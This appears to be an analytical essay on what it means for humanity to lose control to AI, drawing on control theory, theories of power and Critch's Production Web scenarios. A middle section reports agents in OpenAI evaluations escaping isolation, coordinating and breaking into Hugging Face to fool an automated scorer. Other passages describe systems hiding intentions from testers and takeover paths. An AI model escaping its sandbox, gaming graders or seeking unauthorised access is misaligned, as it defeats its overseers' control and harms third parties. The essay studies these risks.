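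The council's means of control have to sense what is happening, decide on a response and intervene, over and over. Sensing fails if the automated buyers learn about demand from a shopping app, because pensioners who pay cash are missing from the data and their local shops stop stocking what they eat. Deciding can fail through feedback, as when two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until a book cost over $23 million. Automated buyers could drive up the price of bread in a similar way if each took a rising flour price as a sign of shortage and bought more. Intervening fails if the buyers order the right amount of flour but a flooded river separates the delivery from the people who need it.

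**Variety of response.** This requirement comes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's *law of requisite variety*, under which a regulator must have enough responses to counter the disturbances it meets. A heater that keeps a house warm in a mild winter may not do so in a blizzard. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system *can* do from what it *will* do, and only what it will do helps in a crisis. The city might have plenty of warehouses and still run short because the buyers never hold more than two days' stock.

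AI can reduce variety while appearing to increase it. The payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for its staff. The company cut back on hiring, service on unusual cases got much worse, and it later started hiring again. Grocers who had dismissed their human buyers might have the same problem in the first bad harvest. AI can also make the world harder to handle, as when people use it to swamp courts with fake evidence or academic journals with fake submissions. Fake suppliers could overwhelm the city's grocers in the same way.

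**Aligned parts.** The goals of the parts must serve the goal of the whole whenever they affect it. A lorry driver's wish to learn the guitar makes no difference to the council. It matters more if the buyers' targets penalise unsold lettuce but not empty shelves, because the buyers then have a reason to order too little. Parts can also work against one another, as when one manager dismisses staff to cut costs while another hires staff to raise output.

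The requirements can conflict. A buyer that had to ask the council to approve every unusual order would be less likely to work against the council but also less able to find flour overnight. Some failures also fit under more than one heading. Chin and colleagues discuss the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA lost in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. One could say that the seal lacked the variety to deal with low temperatures, or that the goal of launching often was misaligned with the goal of launching safely.

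By this account, people lose control all the time, for instance when they miss a train, and Chin and colleagues accept that. They insist on asking who has lost control and at what level. The *Titanic* sank because five of its compartments flooded. If only four had flooded, the crew would have lost control of those compartments but could probably still have reached New York.

### Control transferred, destroyed or dispersed

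No AI system has to gain control of the city's food for any of these failures to happen. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control simply because AI disrupts what they rely on. One party can gain control without another losing it, and several can lose it at once. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the language model services that businesses connect to their own software. If every grocer's buyer ran on the same few models, one fault could leave the council, the grocers and the developers unable to get what they wanted.

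The phrase "people lost control" can therefore describe three different outcomes. We can tell them apart by asking who can now choose what kind of food supply the city has and make that choice happen.

If control has been *transferred*, somebody else now has it. For example, the automated buyers might have begun to coordinate and now decide together what the city eats, whatever the council asks for. Chin and colleagues give the example of a driver who steals a lorry and its cargo, so that the delivery company loses control of the delivery to the driver. A transfer of control to an AI system is the obvious candidate for an AI takeover. If the software company that sells the automated buyers is using them to run the food supply, then the company has taken over, using AI as a tool.

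Control has been *destroyed* if nobody can exercise it any longer. Suppose AI causes a spiral in flour prices that bankrupts the wholesalers, and the people who knew the suppliers left years ago. The shelves are empty and no one knows how to fill them. AI caused the loss of control but doesn't govern anything afterwards.

Control has been *dispersed* if nobody can choose for the city as a whole but many parties still control pieces of the supply. Every buyer meets its own targets and the shops are full. Then the council asks for less processed food, and no buyer can comply without losing customers to the others. No buyer could make the city eat more processed food either, so the council has lost control of what the city eats without anyone else gaining it.

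In the opening case, control is mostly dispersed. Each ministry's AI system reliably affects a budget or a forecast, but none could set the direction of society. One reason to call this a takeover anyway is that AI systems now make the decisions in nearly every area. Control over food in an ordinary market economy is also dispersed, but among people, and nobody calls that a takeover.

One could also argue that dispersal to AI systems is really transfer to them as a group. Chin and colleagues take a broad view of what can be in control. They count even the whole field of mathematics as an entity, with goals that observers infer from what it does, though nobody set them. By that standard, a thousand automated buyers that together keep the city's food cheap and long-lasting might also have a collective goal. But they keep it that way partly because each is constrained by what the others do,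 and the buyers could not decide to change that "goal", either individually or together. It therefore fits poorly with a definition that requires an entity to set and reset its goals. Bales observes that many coordinated systems with narrow goals might act like a single system with a broad one. If the buyers learned to coordinate in this way, dispersal would have turned into transfer.

### Whether humanity had control to lose

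Some critics reply that humanity can't lose control because it never had it. Chin and colleagues mention this objection only in passing, but their description of humanity lends it support. They write that humanity has no defined locus of authority, no explicit objectives and no deliberately designed control loop. Wars, markets and fashions already develop in ways nobody chose, and AI may be just one more of the many things humanity doesn't control.

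Some social theorists go further and hold that nobody can control a political system from outside. In their view, one can only disturb it and see how it responds, so it is more sensible to learn how it works and shape the conditions around it. Chin and colleagues answer that shaping conditions is largely what they mean by control. A city that gets grocers to stock vegetables by changing their incentives has set a goal and achieved it, though it commanded nobody. If such influence doesn't count as control, it is hard to describe the difference between a government that can steer its economy and one that cannot.

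Humanity as a whole has also exercised some control over its future. Scientists found that certain chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer has gradually been recovering. This one success doesn't show that humanity is generally in control, but it is enough to refute the claim that it never has been. Control comes in degrees, so people can lose some of it even if they never had full control or used what they had well.

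As a baseline for how much control people have now, one might say that humanity is in control if whatever it unanimously chooses happens. This is quite easy to satisfy, because unanimity includes everyone who might have resisted. If all of humanity chose to switch off a data centre, its owner and guards would help. Humanity today probably meets this baseline for most things that are physically possible. Surprisingly, the people in the opening case might meet it too. If every institution in the world gave up its AI systems on the same day, none would fall behind the others. People would face some very bad years while they relearned the work, but they could do it. The baseline is therefore not much help in identifying what is wrong in the opening case, and humanity is almost never unanimous.

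Suppose instead that citizens have control only if a bare majority can quickly get a particular thing done, such as making a company switch off a data centre. Liberal democracies fail this test by design. The company has property rights and can go to court, and many of the citizens who want the data centre closed would also want to keep those protections. If this were the baseline, the critics would be right that there was no control to lose.

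A large majority that cares strongly about something has a better chance of getting it within a few years. In the United States, two thirds of each house of Congress can pass a law over the president's veto, and members who want to keep their seats have reason to listen to voters. Democracies meet this baseline some of the time. But legislators don't always want what voters want, officials don't always carry out the law, and a large majority may get nowhere if most of its members lack money or connections. These failures show that some people have far more power than others, which is different from humanity as a whole having none.

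The most useful baseline may be the ability to correct mistakes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes human agency as people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. Chin and colleagues similarly think that a democratic society must be able to correct its errors, and that it may stop being democratic if elections are too far apart or nobody can remove a leader who threatens its foundations. Present democracies meet this baseline imperfectly. Voters remove governments, courts overturn decisions and legislatures repeal bad laws, but often years late.

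People in the opening case can still vote the ministers out, but the new ministers would consult the same systems and would be no more able than the old ones to work out a different course. By this baseline, people have lost something that citizens of present democracies partly have. It is harder to say how much of the loss is due to AI, because companies were breaking laws and people were buying influence long before ministries had AI advisers. To find out, one would have to compare how often voters got an unpopular policy reversed before and after their institutions came to depend on AI.

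## Whether taking control requires intention

Someone can gain control of something without intending to. Suppose a woman inherits most of the shares in a brewery from an aunt she never met. She did nothing to get control of the brewery and didn't know it existed, but she now controls it because she can appoint its directors and decide what it brews. Having control might still require intention, even if gaining it doesn't. The same could be true of AI. Perhaps a system that wanted nothing could never control a society, but a system that wanted only accurate forecasts could still end up in control of one.

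### Whether having control requires intention

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *The Forms of Power*, defined power as "the production of intended effects" and thought of it as a quantity. If two people have similar desires, and one achieves everything the other does and more, that person has more power. If they achieve different things, there is no exact way to compare their power. Russell gave the example of two artists who both want to paint good pictures and get rich. If one paints well and the other gets rich, Russell thought nobody could tell which had more power.

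In the opening case, a ministry's system that aims only at accurate forecasts nearly always produces them, while the minister gets only some of what she wants. Their aims differ, so Russell's definition gives no exact way to rank their power. The definition applies more clearly to society's overall direction, which isn't an exercise of anyone's power because no person or AI system intended it.

The sociologist Dennis Wrong revised this definition to describe power as the capacity of some people to produce intended and foreseen effects on others. Because power is a capacity under this definition, people can have it without using it. The word "foreseen" seems to exclude effects that someone hopes for but has no reason to expect.

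In *Elbow Room* (1984), Daniel Dennett similarly defined control as the ability to drive a thing into whichever of its normal states the controller wants. A driver controls a car because it turns left when she wants it to, but an avalanche that sweeps the car down a hill doesn't control it, because an avalanche wants nothing. In a later lecture, Dennett (2019) stressed the difference between causation and control, citing remote control and ballistic trajectories. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does but can't steer it after firing, whereas a drone pilot can keep correcting the drone's course.

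An agent can also cause something by luck without controlling it. In *The Contours of Control*, Joshua Shepherd describes Frankie, a hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, swings as hard as he can and hits a home run. Frankie intended a home run and his swing caused one, but he would probably have missed if the ball had come in an inch higher. Shepherd therefore measures control by how often an agent would succeed in carrying out a given intention across a large and well-chosen range of circumstances. If a darts player aims at the bullseye 100 times and hits it 11 times, his degree of control is 0.11, but it rises to 0.46 if we count the 46 darts that land within an inch of the bullseye as successes. For Kearns, another philosopher, an agent's control over something depends on how probable the agent's wants and intentions make it. On both accounts, a thing with no wants or intentions has no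 control, because there is nothing for it to succeed at.

Thermostats are an obvious difficulty for this view. In an online exchange with the writer TsviBT, a commenter proposed that control is what control systems do: hold some measurable property close to a reference value despite other influences. A thermostat does this for the temperature of a room. One could reply that a thermostat has a very simple goal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* similarly counts an AI system as able to have goals if it behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way, whether or not it is conscious.

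If so little is needed to have a goal, then requiring goals for control excludes avalanches but very few AI systems. The requirement still limits what a system counts as controlling. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room but not the mood of the people in it, though it affects both. Likewise, the forecasting system controls its forecasts, and perhaps the budgets that depend on them, but not the future of the society, because it has no goal about that future.

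### Power without intention

Other theorists of power think this leaves out too much. The sociologist Steven Lukes argued that people can exercise power without intending its effects or even knowing about them. One of his main examples was Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in American cities. East Chicago, Indiana, passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but neighbouring Gary didn't do so until 1962. Crenson thought this was largely because Gary depended on a single employer, U.S. Steel, whose reputation for power kept the issue from coming up even though the company took little open part in the debate.

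Suppose officials in a ministry stop proposing certain policies because they assume that an AI system would score them badly. The system has never assessed those policies, but it still affects what the ministry considers. Someone who looked only for the system's intended effects would miss this.

Lukes still required that whoever exercises power could have acted differently. Otherwise, we would be describing structures beyond anyone's control. U.S. Steel could have announced that it would accept a clean air law. It is less clear what the ministry's system could have done about policies that nobody showed it.

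Peter Morriss, whose account of power as a capacity Bales uses, also drops the requirement of intention. Someone can have the capacity to do something without intending to do it, so a surgeon has the power to kill her patients even if she only intends to help them. Accounts of *structural power* go further and drop the requirement that an agent hold the power. The political scientist Clarissa Hayward describes power as a network of social boundaries that limit and enable what everyone can do. A teacher who enforces strict rules in a poor school works within such boundaries as much as her pupils do, so the power isn't simply hers.

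Perhaps none of these accounts works for every purpose. Lukes, quoted in an excerpt on Wordtrade, suggests that searching for a single definition of power is probably a mistake, because people are interested in power for such different reasons. Morriss distinguishes between wanting to know what others could do to us, whom to hold responsible, and how good a society is for the people who live in it. Intention matters a lot for responsibility. It matters less to a citizen who wants to know whether her vote can still change anything, since it may have lost its effect even if nobody meant to weaken it.

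If a society has lost the power to change course, anyone who calls this an AI takeover needs to explain why AI systems now hold that power. Accounts of structural power don't explain this. The boundaries Hayward describes constrain everyone, so in the opening case they would constrain the AI systems too.

### Whether a structure can dominate people

Theorists of domination similarly disagree about whether the power involved must have a holder. Bales counts power over people as domination when it is illegitimate, and suggests that it can be illegitimate because its holder could use it against those people's interests or without responding to them. This seems to presuppose a holder.

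The political theorist Frank Lovett holds that only agents, individually or in groups, can dominate people. On his account, people suffer domination to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which another person or group has arbitrary power over them. The laws of a slave society help explain why masters can dominate slaves, but the masters do the dominating. One argument for this view is that arbitrary power is power that its holder can use or withhold at will, and a body of laws has no will. Another is that if social structures such as laws could dominate people, it would be hard to explain why a drought couldn't.

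William Clare Roberts disagrees, arguing in *Marx's Inferno* (2017), a study of Marx's *Capital*, that markets subject people to *impersonal* domination. Everyone in a market society depends for a living on prices, which result from decisions that countless other people make without having to justify them to anyone. A baker might think night work is bad for her staff but still have to bake at night because her competitors do. She has no master, and her competitors are in the same position. But like someone with a master, she can't act on her own judgement of what is best, because she depends on decisions that nobody has to justify to her.

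This also answers the point about droughts, since prices result from what people do, and people could arrange things differently. Lovett could still say that the baker's trouble deserves another name. Their disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what one looks for. Using Lovett's account, one would look for whoever has unchecked power, and using Roberts's, for arrangements that would trap people even if everyone involved were kind.

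Roberts's view gives less support to the idea of an AI takeover than Lovett's does. On Roberts's view, the directors and ministers in the opening case are dominated, because they can't act on their own judgement without falling behind. But competition puts them in this position, and each competitor uses AI systems to keep up. They would face similar pressure if their rivals had hired brilliant human advisers. So the argument, if it succeeds, shows that people can be dominated without a dominator, but not that AI systems dominate the directors and ministers.

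Lovett's view allows for domination by AI systems, provided they are agents. A ministry's AI system has power over officials who can't check its budgets, even if it never sought that power and never uses it. A child born into a slave-owning family can inherit slaves and be their master before forming any intention about them. The ministry's system could be a master in the same way, though it would dominate only one ministry, not the whole society. It would be much harder to see as a master if it could do nothing but forecast accurately.

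Domination may therefore require an agent but not an intention to dominate. Someone who thinks that only agents have power over people can still accept that an AI system acquired such power without trying.

### Weeds, generators and deputies

The dispute is partly about wording. To *seize* something is to aim at having it, but something can "take over" without intending to, as weeds take over a neglected garden.

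A gardener who says that weeds have taken over her lawn seems to mean it literally. If she had said that they marched across the lawn, she would readily admit that this was a figure of speech, but she wouldn't admit that about "taken over".

Weeds don't have the garden as a goal in a simpler sense either. Persistence is often a sign that behaviour is directed at a goal. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) gives the example of a dung beetle taking its ball away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal it. The beetle keeps to its course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand. A bindweed shoot growing round a fence towards the light is a little like this. But the weeds don't persist in pursuing the garden itself. They grow wherever there is soil and light, and would do just as well on a railway embankment.

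Weeds take over a garden by filling it, without intending to or deciding what is planted there, so they are a limited comparison for an AI takeover. A backup generator that takes over when a hospital's mains power fails is a closer comparison, because it does a job that something else was doing. But the hospital's managers still decide which wards get the electricity, and an AI takeover would involve making decisions of that kind.

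A deputy who takes over a school when the head teacher falls ill makes decisions intentionally once she is in charge, but she may have done nothing to get there and may have hoped to avoid it. She has still literally taken over, so "take over" doesn't require an aim of gaining control, even when it means coming to run something.

The noun "takeover" implies intention more strongly than the verb "take over" does. "The deputy's takeover of the school" suggests a plot, probably because the takeovers people usually discuss, of companies and countries, are deliberate. This may be why someone could agree that AI systems have taken over in the opening case but still object to calling it an AI takeover.

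Calling something a takeover, or calling it deliberate, does not settle who is to blame. The friendly takeover of a company is deliberate but may be blameless. When weeds take over a garden, any blame usually goes to the gardener. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel is usually at fault despite intending no harm.

### Grades of deliberateness

An AI system can take control with varying degrees of intention. Suppose a system manages the water of a dry region, and after ten years it decides who gets water and nobody else can run the reservoirs. This could have happened in at least five ways, some more deliberate than others.

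Control of the water supply may have been the system's *final goal*, one it pursued for its own sake. The best evidence would be that the system kept extending its role even when this left less water for everyone and gained it nothing but more control.

Alternatively, the system may have sought control as a *means* of keeping the reservoirs full, because farmers kept opening the sluices. Such a system should stop seeking control when it no longer helps. For example, it would have no reason to continue if it knew that the farmers would reliably leave the sluices alone.

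Control may have been *foreseen but not aimed at*. The system predicted that nobody else would be able to run the pumps after ten years, and carried on because its plan filled the reservoirs. A dentist likewise foresees that drilling will hurt, but doesn't drill harder if the patient feels nothing. In the same way, the system wouldn't stop the council from training a few engineers to run the pumps by hand. Evidence for this grade would include a record of the prediction and signs that the plan would have been the same without it.

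Selection might also have favoured behaviour that expands influence, as in Christiano's account of influence-seeking patterns, except that here no system knowingly seeks influence. Barnyard grass in rice fields, for example, came to look like young rice because farmers pulled up the plants that didn't. Suppose the region tried several versions of the system each year and kept those whose removal would cause the most disruption. After ten years it would have a system that was very hard to remove, even if no version had ever represented its own removal. The evidence for this would mostly be the record of which versions survived and why.

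Finally, there may have been *no relevant tendency*. The system ran the pumps it was told to run, the engineers retired, and the council didn't replace them. The system would have handed back any pump on request, and doing more didn't make a version more likely to survive.

Only the first two histories are seizures, in the sense of gaining control through actions aimed at gaining it. A system that predicted the region's dependence and didn't report it did not seize control, but it might deserve criticism, if a system can deserve any, because people often hold one another responsible for side effects they foresaw. The more practical concern with a tendency due to selection is that it will probably come back after people fix one system, unless they also change how they choose the next.

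A single system can fall into different grades for different outcomes. The water system might have sought control of the sluices as a means, foreseen that this would let it decide which farms survived, and never considered the effect on local elections. Any claim that a system intended to take control therefore has to specify what it intended to control.

### Telling the grades apart

Dennett's *intentional stance* is the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. He defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour one can usefully and extensively predict this way. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes his remark that some computers undeniably qualify, whether or not any computer can be conscious or have thoughts or desires.

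This makes agency look like a matter of interpretation, so List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats the stance's success as evidence of agency, not as its definition. List compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. The evidence is especially strong if we can't explain the system well without the stance. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* explains why we might need it. An animal seeks food in many different ways, prompted by different things it senses, and no single chemical explanation covers them all. In every case, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. If the water system sought control by buying land in one district and lobbying in another, and tried something else wherever it failed, wanting control might be all that these actions had in common.

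The stance alone doesn't separate all the grades. Treating barnyard grass as if it wanted to hide from farmers helps us predict it, although it has no such desire. It differs from something that really wants to hide in how it responds to change. If farmers began pulling up the plants that looked most like rice, each plant would go on looking like rice, and only later generations would differ. An agent that wanted to hide would change its appearance as soon as it learned what the farmers were doing. Similarly, if managers announced that they would now keep the versions that were *easiest* to replace, a system that sought control as a means might adapt at once, but a system with only a selected tendency would behave as before until somebody retrained it.

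List also describes a test for whether a mental state made the difference to an action. The test requires that the agent wouldn't have acted that way without the state, and that with the state, the agent would also have acted that way in other similar circumstances. List's example is someone raising an arm at a meeting because they intend to vote yes.

The test is hard to carry out on people, but developers can run copies of an AI system. They could lead one copy to believe that buying a pumping station would give it no lasting control, and keep everything else the same. If that copy no longer bought the station, the prospect of control had made the difference. They could then make control useless for filling reservoirs. A copy that still sought control would probably want it for its own sake, or for some purpose the developers hadn't thought of.

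Such tests might not find anything as definite as a goal. List discusses the objection that a language model may answer differently depending on who asks and how, so its outputs may not reflect any stable beliefs. He favours the reply that accurate internal representations could help a system predict text, so whether it has beliefs is largely an empirical question. Bales considers a more radical objection, raised by a referee, that a system can't be driven by goals unless it "gives a damn", in the philosopher John Haugeland's sense, and that this requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales thinks the objection has some force but isn't decisive, because future systems might give a damn, and those that don't might still be goal-driven in the way that matters for gaining power.

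Observers could miss an intention to take control or see one where none exists. A system that sought control and knew that people were testing it would have reason to behave as if it didn't, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. Jenann Ismael notes that nature is full of systems that give a misleading impression of centralised control. In the opening case, ministries, companies and courts all come to depend on AI within a generation, and an observer might wrongly suspect a plan.

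### Intention without lasting control

An incident in July 2026 was nearly the reverse of the opening case. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in internal cybersecurity evaluations bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

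Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did and why. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

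The agents' apparent motive was rather narrow. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, but they still tried to pass. They had already found a way to cheat that gave them the right answers, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI wasn't running any such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in their answers.

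Wijk and colleagues also had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. The AI systems classified 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly. They classified 21 as wanting to help their peers or strengthen the group. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely, so the exact numbers may be wrong. In a summary published the next day, Greenblatt (2026) added that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

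This looks like control as a means to an end. The agents deliberately gained access to computers they had no permission to use, often recognising in their reasoning that this was outside their task. Their interest in infrastructure and credentials was also power-seeking in the ordinary sense, since these are useful for many purposes. But they sought control of computers, and none of the motives in the classification was a wish to govern anyone.

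The agents' control of Hugging Face's systems didn't last. A large share of them stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. The break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after that, but the investigation didn't cover it. The water system with no relevant tendency ended up with far more control than these agents, although it never disobeyed anyone.

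The 700 agents cooperated mostly without central direction. One agent coordinated much of the work on fooling the scorer, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that it gave out only about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Other agents took up work on their own initiative or passed it on.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that she had expected to find that the agents wanted to steal answer keys. Compared with the cheating on tests that researchers knew about six months earlier, she felt that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She worries that after another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, agents might try hard to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company and could then gain control of how it develops later systems.

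A commenter wondered whether "rogue agency" was the best description, since the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks and found that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped. This may well be right, but it is a weak objection to Cotra, because it describes agents that seek control as a means. Such agents seek as much control as would help them, which can be a lot even when their goal is modest.

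A modest goal does affect when an agent stops. The agent that coordinated the work on the scorer had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its own task. When other agents found no sign of a connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. The record of its reasoning ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of time instead. But if it did lose interest, that would fit an agent that wanted access only because it might help with its task, since an agent that wanted control of Hugging Face for its own sake would still have had reason to continue.

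## How control can pass to AI systems that do not seek it

The water system with no tendency to seek control ended up running a region's reservoirs because the engineers retired and the council didn't replace them. One council could make that mistake through carelessness, but for something similar to happen across a whole society, many institutions would have to make it and keep making it after some people had noticed. Competition is the usual explanation for why they would. Critics doubt that competition is strong enough, or that it would do much harm if each AI system faithfully served the people it worked for.

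### Critch's agent-agnostic processes

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave an influential version of the explanation in his 2021 *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. ("Multipolar" futures have several AI-enabled powers instead of one.) His first example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted and wanders off, the others keep going and she hurries to catch up. The people at the front choose the route and the rest follow, but different people may be at the front by the end. The walk is *robust* because it survives interference with any one walker, and *agent-agnostic* because it matters little who does which part.

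Talking the whole group of friends out of going to the restaurant may be easier than keeping one of them away. Critch suspects the same is true of some routes to an AI catastrophe. Changing how companies compete might be both easier and more effective than fixing or shutting down a single AI system or company.

His main illustration, a story he calls the Production Web, begins with software that studies a company's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. The managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.

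The most automated companies make deals fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Once this group includes builders, utilities and robotic factories, it can operate without input from other companies. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, who leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap.

The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail they relied on. Nobody can make a legal case against the companies, because competition law is based on harm to consumers and consumers are doing well. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they can't stop the companies, because the facilities are well defended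 and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

In a second version, the software writes code, so engineers lose their jobs before managers do. One company later builds a tool that decides what to make next and instructs the coding software, and managers lose their jobs too. In a third version, managers again lose their jobs first, but some banks keep the companies' business by automating themselves. Governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to do the same or fall behind.

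In all three versions, automation increases and humans lose all control. The ending is the same whether companies automate management or engineering first, and whether the banks automate themselves or automated rivals replace them. Someone who knew only that companies were under pressure to produce faster could predict the overall trend.

The stories only partly show control passing to systems that don't seek it, since somebody or something must have defended the facilities. In a fourth, faster version, automated organisations run anonymous news sites and release information to weaken other companies' bargaining positions. Later, armed drones visit some heads of state to encourage them to give up their nuclear weapons, which is seizure or close to it. The early stages fit the opening case better, because companies simply buy software that works and lose business if they don't.

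### Two descriptions of one outcome

Critch gives two causal descriptions of how humanity ends in these stories. In the *agent-focused* description, many agents destroyed humanity together, and each played a significant part but none was primarily responsible. In the *agent-agnostic* description, competitive pressure to produce led to processes that gradually excluded people from controlling the world, and eventually from existing. Critch thinks the two descriptions are compatible, just as chemistry and biology can both describe a human body.

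The agent-focused description suggests giving every agent a strong preference against pushing people aside, while the agent-agnostic one suggests reducing competition to a tolerable level and finding ways for companies and countries to cooperate. Critch wants both remedies, though he admits that nobody has worked out what level would be tolerable.

The process itself can look like an agent. If a company insists on keeping its human managers, it loses customers to companies that don't, and automation continues much as before. Critch calls this a *control loop* and sketches a definition that would count such a process as an agent made up of other agents. He chose not to use the definition because he thought it would cause more confusion than it was worth.

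The competition that drives automation in the Production Web does not seem to be an agent. If governments made human-run companies more profitable than automated ones, an agent that wanted automation would look for another way to get it, whereas competition would start to favour the human-run companies. This distinction also matters for whether the Production Web is a takeover, because if the process were an agent, there would be an obvious answer to who took over.

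### How quickly competition could shift output

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how competition could shift most production to AI-run firms without any firm changing its policy. Suppose that some firms delegate all their decisions to AI, the rest delegate none, and no firm ever switches. Each year, the delegating firms' output grows by a factor *r* relative to that of the others.

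If the delegating firms produce a share *s* of all output, their odds are *s*/(1 − *s*), and these odds multiply by *r* every year. A share of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and a share of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Going from 5% to 95% therefore multiplies the odds by 19 × 19 = 361, which takes ln 361 / ln *r* years. This is about 120 years if *r* is 1.05, 32 years if *r* is 1.2, and 8.5 years if *r* is 2.

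The change is easy to underestimate at first. With *r* at 1.2, the delegating firms produce less than a fifth of output after eight years, almost half after 16 and about four fifths after 24. Nobody in the model decides that AI should run the economy, and no firm changes how it is run.

The model leaves out many factors. Firms would copy successful rivals, which would speed up the shift to AI-run firms. The shift would slow if customers preferred dealing with people, governments taxed or restricted AI-run firms, or the advantage of delegating shrank as the easy gains ran out. New firms would also enter and others would fail.

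Above all, the share of output that delegating firms produce does not measure how much control people have lost. Delegating firms could produce 95% of all output on terms that let their owners take back any decision the next day. People could also lose control when the share was only 5%, if that 5% included the only companies able to run the power grid. The firms in the opening case wouldn't count as delegating in this model, because their directors still sign everything.

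### Would an aligned firm turn against its shareholders?

Christiano objected to the Production Web in the comments under Critch's essay. He argued that a firm whose AI systems were aligned with its shareholders would also automate fully, join the same network of trades and produce as efficiently as any other firm. He asked at what point such a firm would use its resources against its shareholders' interests.

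Competition gives us reason to expect firms to produce and invest a great deal. But we can't infer from this what happens to the proceeds, and people today mostly produce things to get other things they want. If a firm's automated chief executive really served the shareholders, it would presumably tell the board that the company was heading for disaster. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had worked to build factories.

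In the model, *r* compares firms that delegate with firms that don't. In his objection, Christiano instead compares automated firms that serve people with automated firms that don't. He thought the cost of serving people would be tiny. He estimated that if everyone else saved 99% of their income and he saved only 95%, his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is simply proportional to saving, his share would fall by only about a third. On that assumption, *r* is about 1.03 in a year when the economy doubles, and the thriftier group would need about 210 such years to go from a 5% share to a 95% share.

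Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly so that the board can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board eventually tells it to act without them. It warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board does this while wishing that the others would stop. Critch sees this mainly as a failure to bargain, since no board can safely be the only one that still holds the meetings. Small imperfections also compound. Although 0.9999 is very nearly 1, multiplying it by itself a million times gives practically zero.

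Christiano thought this system was plainly misaligned. To him, a system that keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want is a central example of what alignment research is supposed to prevent.

Another commenter suggested that the two disagreed about how hard the meetings would be. If a small team could check and correct a system in a couple of days, a board that skips this is giving in to competition, and Critch's description fits. If each check took a large part of the effort that went into training the system, nobody has really solved alignment, and Christiano's description fits better. This would explain a lot of the disagreement, and developers could find out which is true by measuring how much effort it takes to correct their systems as the systems become more capable.

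Shulman also objected to Critch that a handful of governments have enough power to regulate any company, and have done so for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn these governments about what was coming, and there are few enough leading powers to make an agreement feasible. Shulman therefore thought that reasonably good alignment between each AI system and its user would prevent most of these scenarios, though he acknowledged that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks.

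Shulman's argument is convincing about extinction, which no leader wants, but less so about the opening case, where an honest adviser would have no catastrophe to report. People in that case dislike the direction society is taking, but they may disagree about what is wrong with it, and some governments may like that direction. An excellent adviser could draft a treaty under which every country changed course together, but couldn't make the other countries sign it.

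### When institutions stop needing people

Christiano asked about shareholders, but most people depend on companies and governments that they don't own or run. An AI system can serve one person well and leave another with less power. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested this in small simulated worlds containing an AI assistant, the person it helps and a bystander. When a highly capable assistant inferred its user's goal and pursued it, the bystander lost power in 96% of the worlds. This fell to 27% when the assistant tried to maximise its user's empowerment instead. More capable assistants didn't always do more damage. The simulations are too simple to estimate how often this would happen in a real economy, but they show that aligning an assistant with its user doesn't necessarily protect anyone else.

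*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to do the work. A state that let its population starve would soon have no soldiers or taxpayers. The paper argues that this need for people matters more than it seems to, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

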